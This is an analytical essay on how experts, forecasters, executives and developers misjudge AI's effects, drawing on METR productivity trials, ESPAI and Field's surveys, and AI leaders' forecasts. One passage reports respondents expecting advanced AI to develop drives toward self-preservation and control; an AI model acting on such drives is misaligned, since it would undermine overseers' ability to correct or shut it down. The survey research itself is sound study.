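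In the spring of 2025, AI could match top virologists on a written test, but in a laboratory trial that summer, novices with access to AI gained no measurable advantage. These findings are compatible because a test question presents the problem with the relevant facts already selected, while a novice at a bench has to notice that something is wrong, describe it accurately, understand the advice and carry it out by hand. Someone who knew only the test score would probably expect AI to help novices much more than it did, and someone who knew only the trial result would probably underrate the model.

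### Developers who felt faster

Software developers use AI on their own work every day, so they might be expected to know how much time it saves them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a METR study, tested this with 16 experienced developers who contributed to open-source software, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. They had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged over a million lines of code.

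Each developer listed real jobs, such as bugs to fix, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The equivalent of a coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on that job. Because developers described each job before the flip, they could not save the easy ones for AI. The 246 completed jobs took two hours on average. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

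METR also asked 34 economists and 54 ML researchers and industry specialists, some from frontier labs, to predict the result. It gave them a detailed description of the trial and paid them for accuracy. The table shows everyone's answers as the time needed for a job that takes 100 minutes without AI.

| Source | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 61 |
| ML experts' forecast | 62 |
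| Developers' forecast | 76 |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 80 |
| Measured result | 119 |

AI made the developers slower. The 95% confidence interval runs from 102 to 139 minutes, so the size of the slowdown is uncertain, but even the lower end is far from any of the forecasts. After many hours of using the tools, the developers still believed AI had made them faster.

They knew their tasks well enough to predict roughly which would take longer. The correlation between predicted and actual times was 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without it, where 1 is a perfect correlation. But they were wrong about whether AI would shorten the work.

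The developers had little chance to discover this from experience. They did each job only once, either with AI or without it, and never saw how long it would have taken the other way. Each of them completed about 15 jobs, which took anywhere from minutes to hours, so a difference of a fifth was hard to notice. Screen recordings show that with AI they spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing instructions, waiting, checking the AI's output and doing nothing visible. Some said that the work took less effort with AI, and they may have mistaken ease for speed, though Becker and colleagues could not establish whether that contributed to the slowdown.

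Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI and already knew their projects very well. The projects were large and complex, and much of what mattered about them was not written down where the AI could use it. The AI was also unreliable, and developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Becker and colleagues warn against generalising from this setting, and think the same tools may have sped up work on small new projects or unfamiliar code.

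### Why METR could not simply repeat the trial

The 2025 result applies to tools that are now more than a year and a half old. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, but Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, judge its results unreliable because some developers and jobs were missing from it. Some developers refused to do half their work without AI, between 30% and 50% of participants said they had withheld some jobs, and one participant finished none of the jobs for which AI was forbidden.

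For example, a developer might have ten jobs that each take 100 minutes by hand. If AI cuts five of them to 50 minutes each and doesn't affect the rest, it saves a quarter of the total time. But if the developer submits only the five jobs that AI doesn't affect, the trial will find no saving.

With this distortion, the ten returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Neither result rules out zero effect. METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, and that the raw figures understate the speed-up. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on jobs that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. By then, developers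 seem to have had some idea of where AI would help.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids the refusals by letting everyone use AI. In this pilot, published on November 30, participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains AI models. METR randomly assigned them either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Everyone had the same task, so nobody could withhold the tasks that suited AI best. But because the pilot compares two models, it can't show how much faster either is than working without AI. A program's running time is also easy to check, and AI does best on work that is easy to check.

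METR therefore has no reliable current figure comparing work with AI to work without it, and the available substitutes depend on somebody's estimate of how long the work would have taken by hand. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026. At the median, they said that AI made their work three times as fast but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR asked. Speed and value differ because people take on different work when AI makes it quicker. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive data display in an hour that would have taken days by hand, but the display may add little to the project.

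METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group in the survey. METR tentatively suggests that they knew about the 2025 trial and corrected for it. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

METR (2026) also analysed 5,305 records of work that seven of its technical staff did with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in January 2026. An AI model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed without AI. By these estimates, the agent made the work 1.5 to 13 times as fast, depending on the person. The researcher who did the analysis treats these figures as an upper limit on the productivity gain, since people give the agent the jobs that suit it and do some work only because AI makes it quick. In a sample of one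 person's work, about 47% of the estimated time was for things that person would not otherwise have done. The 59% of Anthropic's staff who said that AI cuts a task to a quarter of the time or less were likewise comparing it with work they had not done by hand.

### From more code to more software

Counting what developers produce avoids asking how long the work would have taken without AI, but the result depends on what researchers count. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. It counted pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues review before accepting them. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. New recruits do not explain the rise, because the 246 developers who were active in both periods slightly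 more than doubled their own numbers. The share of changes that the company later reversed did not increase.

Monthly spending on Claude Code rose much faster than the number of pull requests, from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. Spending per pull request rose more than tenfold but was still only about $19 in April, not counting other AI tools or the time colleagues spent on reviews. The doubling of pull requests is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the company had ordered a doubling of output and a developer can split one change into two.

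In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied what happens further along, as code becomes a product that people use. They followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, and matched their activity to records of their AI use. They compared how three generations of tools affected commits, the individual changes that developers save. Autocomplete, which suggests the next few lines, raised commits by 40%. Adding interactive agents brought the total gain to 140%, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180%.

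Demirer and colleagues found much smaller gains at the later stages of software development. Commits rose 180%, but projects rose 50% and releases, the versions that developers make available to users, rose 30%. Across four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately and total use did not rise.

They explain this with bottlenecks in the human work around the code. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A standard formula in economics gives a rough idea of the consequences. Let $C$ be the amount of coding, $H$ the human work that turns code into a release, and $Y$ the number of releases, all equal to 1 before AI. With an elasticity of 0.25,

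$$Y = \left[a\,C^{-3} + (1-a)\,H^{-3}\right]^{-1/3}$$

The weight $a$ reflects how much coding matters. If $a$ is 0.57, a 180% increase in coding ($C = 2.8$) gives $Y = 1.30$, which matches the 30% rise in releases. Doubling coding from there would raise $Y$ only to 1.32, while increasing the human work by 10% instead would raise it to 1.42. At that point, better coding tools would add little unless AI also took over some of the reviewing and deciding.

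A programmer and a business owner at the same company can therefore give accurate accounts that seem to contradict each other. If a company that made 1,000 commits and ten releases a month saw the same changes as in the study, it would now make 2,800 commits and 13 releases, and its customers would use its software as much as before. The programmer would report that output had nearly tripled. MIT Sloan quotes one of the researchers on programmers who now do in minutes what used to take an entire day. The owner would report three more releases, a larger AI bill and no extra business. They start to disagree about AI when the programmer concludes that AI will soon triple the economy's output, or the owner concludes that AI can't really program.

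### What executives and employees report

Most executives give the same answer as the owner. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Central banks backed three of the four surveys, which helped recruit genuine executives from a broad range of firms.

About 69% of the firms used AI, yet 89% of executives said it had not affected productivity at their firm over the past three years, and more than 90% said it had not affected employment. For the next three years, they forecast on average that AI would raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8%, and cut employment by 0.7%, or about 1.75 million jobs across the four countries. US executives expected a productivity gain of 2.25%.

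Yotzov and colleagues argue that executives are well placed to judge AI's effects on their own firms. Executives see the sales and staffing figures but, like METR's developers, can't see what would have happened without AI. The productivity question was about sales per employee, which also depends on prices and demand. A gain of half a per cent a year would be almost impossible to pick out, so an answer of "no impact" may mean only that the executive couldn't detect one. Executives also have limited experience of the tools, using AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week.

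Executives in four countries forecast, on average, that AI would cut employment at their firms by 0.7% over three years, while US employees who answered the same questions expected a 0.5% increase. The three years aren't over, so neither forecast can be checked yet. Part of the gap may be a difference between countries. The rest could come from what each group knows, since employees who see AI handle one part of a job also see all the work that remains, while executives decide whether to replace the people who leave.

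Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed another 734 executives and also found that AI use was widespread but shallow, consisting mainly of subscriptions at most firms. On balance, companies expected AI to cut jobs slightly in the near term. Baslandze and colleagues describe a productivity paradox, the familiar pattern in which a new technology seems useful well before the gains appear in productivity figures. They think the reason is probably that revenue from AI takes time to arrive. If so, the executives' reports are accurate for now but a poor guide to what AI will eventually do for their firms.

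### Which way the errors ran

AI matched experts on a test sooner than people expected, but it helped people finish real work less than expected. Biology experts and superforecasters predicted that AI would take longer than it did to match experts on a virology troubleshooting test. Other biology experts and superforecasters overestimated how much it would help novices in a laboratory, and developers, economists and ML experts overestimated how much it would help with programming in early 2025.

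Whether people were too sceptical or too enthusiastic depended more on the question than on which group they belonged to. When people judge what AI can do, they may rely on their experience of older models, which go out of date within months. When they judge its effect on a job, they may picture the part that AI does well and forget the checking, explaining and deciding around it.

These cases don't show how common such errors are, because studies in which experts turn out to be right attract less attention. The errors about AI's effect on work may also be temporary. The developers whom AI slowed by 19% in early 2025 were probably working faster with it a year later, so anyone who still cites the slowdown as a fact about current tools is probably underestimating them.

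## Who joins each group and who answers surveys

Some of the gaps between groups may be selection effects. Some may have existed before people learned anything about AI from their work, and others may exist only among the people who answer surveys.

Selection can happen when people choose a field. People who worry about AI may be more likely to go into safety research, which can make safety researchers more worried than other engineers even in a survey that everyone answers. Selection can also happen when somebody decides whom to call an expert or a superforecaster, because changing who counts as an expert can change the average expert view even if nobody changes their mind. Finally, people decide whether to answer a survey, and if some kinds of people answer more often than others, the sample may not represent the group.

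### Who answers

Suppose 200 of 1,000 ML researchers are highly concerned about AI. If 30% of them answer a survey and 10% of the other 800 do, the organisers will hear from 60 highly concerned people and 80 others:

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.3}{0.2 \times 0.3 + 0.8 \times 0.1} = \frac{0.06}{0.14} \approx 0.43$$

So 43% of respondents are highly concerned, compared with 20% of researchers.

The size of the error depends on the ratio between the two response rates, here three to one, and not on the overall rate of 14%. If 90% of the highly concerned and 30% of everyone else answered, the overall rate would rise to 42%, but the highly concerned would still be 43% of respondents. Organisers therefore need to lower that ratio. Paying people may help, because it gives the uninterested a reason to answer. If a payment raised both rates by ten points, to 40% and 20%, the highly concerned would make up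 33% of respondents.

ESPAI's response rates are close to the one in this example. In 2022 AI Impacts contacted about 4,271 researchers, and 17% answered. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) covers the next round, in which the organisers emailed 20,066 authors. About 8% of the emails bounced, and 15% of the people with working addresses answered at least one question. In a pilot, the organisers had offered payment to one random set of 1,003 people and nothing to another. After comparing the response rates, they offered everyone $50.

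The 2023 survey invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. AI Impacts points out that people could see only three pages of questions before they had to answer one, and human extinction first came up on the third. About 15% of those who saw the questions left without answering any. Of those who answered at least one, 95% reached the end, so few people can have quit because they objected to later questions.

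Some researchers did refuse the survey because of their opinions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. He objected that many questions were written from the perspective of people who fear extinction, and that some required respondents to assume machines would one day outperform people at every task. In 2024 AI Impacts invited non-respondents to explain why they hadn't taken part. Only 12 did, and two gave reasons of this sort. AI Impacts thinks such people could make up about a tenth of non-respondents, but doubts the share is that high.

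Two harsh tests can show how much difference these people could make. In 2023, 57.8% of respondents saw at least a 5% chance that machines able to do every task would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. About 10.3% said they were particularly interested in smarter-than-human machines, and this group probably includes nearly all the safety researchers. The first test is to assume that everyone in this group gave at least 5% and leave them out. The second is to assume that a tenth of non-respondents refused because of their opinions and would all have given less than 5%, while the other non-respondents resemble the people who answered.

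| Assumption | Share giving at least 5% |
|---|---|
| Everyone who answered | 58% |
| Leave out people with a particular interest | 53% |
| Add people who refused because of their opinions | 53% |
| Do both | 48% |

Neither assumption alone takes the median below 5%, and both together take it only slightly below. AI Impacts separately checked the respondents who had given the subject little or very little thought. Their median for extinction or a similar disaster was also 5%.

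ESPAI's median therefore didn't come from a minority of campaigners, but the checks can't rule out a milder difference in willingness to answer across the whole field. If 17% of the researchers who give at least 5% responded, compared with 12% of the rest, those who give at least 5% would be just under half of all researchers. Somebody who has never thought about extinction may still answer a survey about the future of AI because the topic seems exciting.

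AI Impacts also looked up details of people who had not answered. Women were about two-thirds as likely to answer as the average person contacted. Those who answered expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but women were only about a tenth of the researchers, so their lower response rate could not have shifted the totals much. People who took their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely to answer. Those who answered expected human-level AI sooner and gave higher estimates of risk, so a fuller sample would probably have shown slightly more concern. Researchers with over 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to answer, but their opinions were close to everyone else's. These comparisons work only for traits in public records, which don't show how interested someone is in the future of AI.

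### Researchers who want to slow down

Who answers a survey matters just as much for questions about what people want. In the 2023 ESPAI survey, 675 respondents said which speed of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity. About 35% chose a slower pace, 27% the current pace and 38% a faster one.

A later survey suggests less enthusiasm for fast progress. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (November 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. Sandle takes this as a sign that unease has spread beyond a small group of safety campaigners.

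The two results don't form a trend, though opinion may well have moved that way. In 2023, respondents chose how fast they wanted AI in general to progress, with no option to stop it. Someone who wants to slow frontier AI may be happy for smaller models to improve quickly.

The surveys may also have reached different kinds of people, because response rates vary widely. A team at University College London heard from over 4,000 AI researchers in more than 90 countries, as Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes, yet AI Impacts puts that survey's response rate at 4%, about a quarter of ESPAI's. With a majority, the ratio of response rates can decide which side appears to be larger. If 55% of respondents want to slow down, and people with that view were one and a half times as likely to answer, the share among everyone invited is

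$$\frac{0.55}{0.55 + 1.5 \times 0.45} \approx 0.45$$

An invitation that mentions catastrophic risk would make such a ratio more likely, and a neutral one that offers payment would make it less likely. The headline figure from November can't show which way the whole field leans, because the figure depends on who was invited and how many replied.

A petition has no response rate. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI research. The signatures show that at least this many insiders support the request and that concern about speed exists inside the labs. They don't show what share of insiders agree, because an employee who didn't sign may disagree, may worry about a manager's reaction or may never have seen the statement.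 A signatory may also want the tools to exist without wanting to use them yet.

### Two outlooks among AI experts

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) looked for the beliefs behind such differences. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability someone gives to an AI catastrophe. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors at the NeurIPS conference, and 111 took part, or about 10%. Two-thirds were academics and 16% worked in industry. Safety researchers made up 9%, ten people at most, and most of them came from the Cambridge fellowship that supported Field's study. People learned from the consent form that the questions would cover AI safety, so those who were sceptical of the topic or bored by it had more warning than ESPAI gave them.

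Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale, and their answers tended to follow one of two outlooks. People who saw AI as a controllable tool thought that future AIs would have no goals of their own, that we could always turn them off and that talk of catastrophe was overstated. They also wanted AGI sooner. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and wanted researchers to worry about catastrophe. Field inferred these outlooks from moderate correlations between answers, so many respondents probably held a mixture of the two.

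Field also asked how well people knew certain ideas from safety research and from ordinary machine learning. The table shows how many had never heard of each idea or had only heard of it.

| Idea | Little or no familiarity |
|---|---|
| The alignment problem | 33% |
| Scalable oversight: supervising AI that is more capable than people | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence: AIs with different goals tend to seek the same means, such as survival | 63% |
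| Empirical risk minimisation, a basic principle of machine learning | 43% |
| Markov random fields, a specialised statistical model | 41% |

Only 21% knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well. Field writes in the abstract that 21% "had heard of" it, which understates how many had. The low figure is less striking because two-fifths of the experts barely knew the name of a basic principle of machine learning, their own subject. People can also hold an idea without knowing its name. About 51% agreed that drives towards self-preservation would emerge in advanced AI, which is close to what instrumental convergence means.

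The people least familiar with AI safety ideas were also the least worried. Of those who knew scalable oversight at least fairly well, 15% thought we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from rejecting it. If so, teaching people about the research should reduce the disagreement.

Selection would produce the same pattern. A person who already fears AI reads about safety, learns the vocabulary and perhaps takes a job in the field, while an unworried colleague has no reason to read the papers. The pattern is also weak, with a correlation of −0.23 between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate the risks. Familiarity therefore accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief (0.23 squared).

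The few safety researchers could have produced most of that correlation by themselves. Let $p$ be their share of the sample, $\Delta x$ how much more familiar they are with the idea than everyone else, $\Delta y$ how far their belief differs, and $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_y$ the standard deviations of the two answers. If familiarity and belief are unrelated within each group, the correlation across the whole sample is still

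$$r = \frac{p(1-p)\,\Delta x\,\Delta y}{\sigma_x \sigma_y}$$

Field's figures give $p = 0.093$, $\Delta y$ of about −1.75 and $\sigma_y = 1.19$. If safety researchers scored two points higher on the five-point familiarity scale, and the standard deviation on that scale was 1.3, $r$ would be about −0.19, which is most of the correlation Field found. Repeating the analysis without the safety researchers would show whether any correlation remains among ordinary academics and engineers.

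Field did try teaching respondents something, by having each read one of four randomly assigned passages. Three were warnings by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a WIRED article that did not mention AGI. Respondents were slightly more concerned afterwards, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. Field reads this as a sign of settled worldviews. The evidence for that is weak, because only 87 people got past this stage, or about 22 per passage. Each reading also took under five minutes, and a sceptic might well need longer study to change their mind.

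### Who gets called an expert

The respondents to Field's survey, ESPAI and LEAP all appear in headlines as "AI experts", but their qualifications differ. Field included anyone with graduate coursework in machine learning or a year of professional experience. The researchers surveyed for ESPAI had each published at a leading venue in the previous year. LEAP's experts include policy specialists who may never have trained a model.

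The choice of whom to survey can change the result. On Field's five-point scale, academics averaged 3.27 for the statement that people overstate catastrophic risks, which is slight agreement, while safety researchers averaged 1.57, which is firm disagreement. A panel with nine academics for every safety researcher would average 3.1, and an evenly split panel would average 2.4. A reporter could truthfully write that experts lean towards agreeing with the statement, based on the first panel, or towards disagreeing, based on the second.

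Panels that exist to study risk may differ from both. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, between 2025 and 2030. If the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be $1 - 0.9^{18}$, or 85%. LEAP's median expert gave a 62% chance to a disaster that needed to kill only 50 people and had 20 more years to happen. People who agree to rank the risks of AI may worry about them more than most, though dividing the danger into 24 parts may also inflate the total, and the risks surely overlap.

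### How superforecasters are chosen

Superforecasters earned their label mainly by finishing in the top 2% of IARPA's forecasting tournament. A typical question was whether a leader would lose office or two countries would sign a treaty before a certain date. Most such events don't happen by the deadline, so a tournament of this kind rewards people who don't expect dramatic change.

In a hypothetical example, Cora gives every proposed change a 10% chance and Dan gives every one a 30% chance. The table shows their average Brier scores, where lower is better.

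| How often change happens | Cora (always 10%) | Dan (always 30%) |
|---|---|---|
| On 10% of questions | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| On 40% of questions | 0.33 | 0.25 |

If change is rare, Cora wins the tournament and the label. If the organisers then ask about a technology in which change is common, Dan would do better, but they haven't invited him. Groups chosen this way may underestimate fast technical progress even though their record is real.

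Actual superforecasters are much better than Cora. They distinguish between questions, and a good forecaster who notices that AI milestones keep arriving early should raise the base rate. The tournament also scored forecasts each day a question was open, which rewarded people who revised promptly when news came in. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, LEAP's superforecasters raised their estimate of AI's effect on society about twice as much as experts did.

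Fast revision is only a partial defense against the criticism that forecasters are too cautious. It helps when a question stays open and forecasters can update their estimates every week. But a government that must decide this year whether to build a power station has to rely on today's forecast, and an excellent one in 2029 will be of little use. Large upward revisions are also what we would expect if the earlier estimates had been too low.

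Superforecasters are not cautious about everything, either. They expected more from AI-discovered drugs than LEAP's experts did, and less from driverless cars. A better test would use everyone who entered the original tournament, including the 98% who did not become superforecasters. If people with better geopolitical scores give later dates for AI milestones, the tournament selected for caution about AI. If scores and dates are unrelated, something else explains any caution.

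### Joining because of a belief

Selection by belief is clearest among safety researchers and the founders of AI companies, because few people would enter either group without expecting AI to become very powerful. Carlsmith, for example, had worked for years on the hypothesis that powerful AI would arrive soon when he joined Anthropic. Field's respondents show the same tendency. Safety researchers were the most worried group and also agreed most with the statement that existing methods can produce AGI, averaging 3.57, compared with 2.40 for academics and 2.29 for industry staff.

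Founders and safety researchers often disagree about danger but agree that AI will advance quickly. That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because people who thought AI would stall had little reason to join either group. The two groups would agree about speed even if neither had learned anything since joining. Founders are also filtered after they join, because those who bet on an AI product too early ran out of money, and reporters now interview the ones who didn't. The belief in fast progress could still be right, and the people who took AI seriously first may have done so because they understood it best.

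Academic AI may select for caution. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), an academic's account of an event that the safety nonprofit FAR.AI held in October 2026, reports that academics there disliked speculating about the far future. It traces this to the "AI winters", periods after researchers had promised too much and the field had acquired a bad reputation. Academics came to prefer rigorous current results to predictions. Students who enjoy bold predictions may avoid the field, and those who enter it may learn to keep their predictions to themselves.

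In ESPAI's 2023 data, respondents with more experience were less likely to see at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome. The share who did was 57.8% overall, 54.4% among people with at least five years in their field, 51.4% with at least ten and 48.0% with at least twenty. Learning could explain this if people worry less as they gain experience. Selection could also explain it if recent recruits arrived more worried, perhaps because worry about AI drew them to the field. A single survey can't separate these explanations because it records each person's views only once.

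Surveying the same people over time would help separate selection from later changes in belief. Researchers could ask students for their forecasts at the start of a doctorate, before they choose between a safety group, a frontier lab, a start-up and a university, and then ask again every year. Suppose the students who later become safety researchers initially estimate a 15% chance of catastrophe on average, and the others estimate 5%. Five years later, the averages are 25% and 6%. Of the 19-point gap, 10 points existed before anyone took a job and so reflect selection. The other 9 developed afterwards and could come from evidence, colleagues or the rewards of the job.

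The researchers would also have to keep following people who leave. Imagine a safety organisation whose 100 staff give an average of 20%. If 30 sceptics who average 5% resign, the average among the remaining 70 rises to

$$\frac{100 \times 20 - 30 \times 5}{70} \approx 26$$

When an organisation's staff changes, surveys taken before and after can make it look as if the staff have grown more alarmed, even if nobody has changed their mind. LEAP avoids this error by comparing the same people's answers over time. But its members had already chosen their careers when it began in 2025, so it can show how their views change from then on but not what they believed before they chose those careers.

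## What each group gains from its answer

People who chose a career in AI because of a belief may later earn money, praise or promotion by holding it. For example, three founders might all say in public that AI will replace accountants by 2028. Eva tells investors 2028 but privately expects 2035. Finn sincerely expects 2028, because years of asking for investment have made him quicker to accept good news than bad. Gita already expected it as a student and started her company because of that.

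Incentives explain Eva's lie and Finn's wishful thinking. Gita's forecast reflects a selection effect, because Gita held it before there was anything to gain. Eva would refuse a large bet on 2028, while Finn and Gita would both accept one, so offering a bet can expose a lie but can't distinguish wishful thinking from a long-held conviction.

### Founders' confidence in their own firms

The classic evidence on founders' optimism comes from small American businesses. *Entrepreneurs' Perceived Chances for Success* (Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg, 1988) analysed a spring 1985 survey of 2,994 new business owners. Nearly half were in retail, and the median owner had been in business for a year. Half had put in at least $20,000 and worked 60 hours a week or more, so they had good reason to think about their chances.

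The owners rated the odds that their own business would succeed, from 0 to 10 out of 10, and then the odds for "any business like yours".

| Answer | Own business | Any business like it |
|---|---|---|
| Average odds | 8.1 in 10 | 5.9 in 10 |
| Share saying 7 in 10 or better | 81% | 39% |
| Share saying 10 in 10 | 33% | 11% |

Earlier studies had found that between 50% and 71% of businesses closed or changed hands within five years. Those figures are only a rough measure of failure, because some owners may have sold at a profit. The gap between how owners rated their own chances and those of similar businesses is harder to justify. Some owners do run better firms than their competitors, but 68% rated their own chances higher and only 5% rated them lower. Owners with more education, capital or experience should have been more confident, but nine such characteristics together explained about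 1% of the variation in the owners' answers.

These owners were answering a questionnaire and had no investor to impress. Cooper and colleagues suggest that people exaggerate the merits of an option they have chosen, and that entrepreneurs tend to believe they control their own fate. An owner who has spent the family savings on a shop gains comfort and energy from believing it will succeed, even without telling anyone, which makes this an incentive effect like Finn's.

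Selection can produce the same optimism even when nobody is rewarded for it. Suppose 100 people each consider opening the same kind of shop, which has a 50% chance of succeeding. Their estimates of that chance spread evenly from 30% to 70%, so they are right on average. If only those who estimate at least 60% go ahead, the new owners' estimates will average 65%, which was already 15 points too high before they signed a lease.

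An experiment by the economists Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo in 1999 tested whether such confidence leads too many people to start businesses. In groups of 12 to 16, participants decided privately whether to enter a market with room for a set number of profitable firms, between two and eight. The best-ranked entrants, up to that number, shared $50. Every other entrant lost $10, and people who stayed out neither gained nor lost. If $E$ people enter a market with room for $c$, and $E$ is at least $c$, their combined profit in dollars is

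$$50 - 10(E - c)$$

When there is room for four entrants, the ninth wipes out the group's profit. Chance decided the ranking in some rounds and skill at puzzles or trivia decided it in others, and participants didn't learn their ranks until all the entry decisions were over. More people entered when skill counted. The excess was larger still when participants had volunteered knowing that skill would matter, apparently because they forgot that their rivals had volunteered for the same reason. Participants also predicted how many would enter, and many who expected the entrants as a group to lose money entered anyway because they thought they would do better than the others.

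Grieco and Hogarth explain excess entry differently. They argue that people like taking uncertain gambles in areas where they feel competent, even if they don't overrate their chances, and their experiment supported this. This may explain why people enter, but it fits Cooper's survey less well, because the owners in that survey stated their odds directly and put them too high.

Neither study shows that founders overestimate technology. In *Overconfidence*, Collins warns against confusing the belief that one is better than others with expecting too much from an event. The head of an AI company could badly overrate the company's chance of beating its rivals and still be right about what AI will do by 2030.

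### Company leaders' deadlines

AI company leaders have made predictions about AI that are specific enough to check, at least roughly. Three of these predictions had deadlines in 2025.

| Leader | Date | Prediction | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, xAI | April 2024 | AI "smarter than any one human" | Around the end of 2025 |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | January 2025 | AI agents may "join the workforce" and materially change companies' output | End of 2025 |
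| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | March 2025 | AI "writing 90 percent of the code" | September 2025 |

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks all three as missed. Musk didn't specify how to test whether AI is smarter than a human, so anyone who grades his prediction has to choose a test. Altman wrote that agents "may" join the workforce, which is hard to prove wrong, but few companies noticed a change in output by the deadline. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, which ended in January 2026, 89% of executives reported no effect on productivity over the previous three years. Seven months later, AI agents at Anthropic were working six hours for every hour employees worked. Altman's prediction therefore came true a little late at AI companies, if hours of work are the test, but it had not come true for most other firms by the deadline.

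Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of "the code" within three to six months, but didn't specify whose code. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code merged into its production software, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). That share may be below 90%, and Anthropic is just one company that is unusually keen to use AI. Amodei had also thought AI might be writing essentially all code by March 2026, which had not happened even at Anthropic by August.

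Suppose AI was writing 90% of the relevant code by August 2026, 17 months after Amodei's prediction. Most people would call the prediction wrong because it missed its deadline, in this case by 11 months. Amodei would still have been closer than someone who had said five years in March 2025, which would have been 43 months too late, but further off than someone who had said two years, which would have been seven months too late.

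Which rule is fairer depends on what people did with the prediction. A company that stopped hiring programmers in the spring of 2025, expecting AI to do their work by September, would have been short of staff for a year. But a student starting a four-year degree would have found Amodei's date more useful than the five-year one. Any grace period needs a limit fixed in advance, because without one, a prediction that a possible event will happen could never be counted as wrong.

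All three leaders erred in the direction that attracts investors. This is consistent with exaggeration, but the sample also makes exaggeration more likely to appear. AI Forecast Ledger picks the most attention-grabbing predictions, and those with early deadlines are judged first. By August 2026 it had settled five of its 12 forecasts, while longer-term ones, such as Hassabis's five to ten years for AGI, remained open. In Benjamin Todd's wider tally of forecasts from October 2026, company leaders were only slightly too optimistic.

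### Reasons to understate

An AI company that exaggerates what its models can do may attract investors, recruits and customers, but it can also lose by appearing too advanced. Legislators may regulate a company that reports dangerous abilities, and anyone harmed by its products could cite its own warnings in court. Rivals may copy any methods it discloses. Its safety policy may require expensive precautions once it admits that a model has crossed a capability threshold.

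Anthropic's policy contains a threshold of this kind. The company must recognise that the threshold has been met if it observes or expects that AI's contribution to research will roughly double the pace at which AI capabilities improve. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the company compares this pace with what it would expect without much help from AI, and with the fastest sustained progress it saw before AI helped much. A doubling that came only from more staff or computing power would not count. Once the threshold is met, the company plans to record critical development work, look for misconduct by people and AI systems, and carry out ambitious security research.

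Anthropic wrote in its August 2026 public risk report that AI was making its research significantly faster, but by less than a factor of two. METR also read the private version. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two, and that the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used the private figures to calculate that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and concluded that the public report had understated the acceleration.

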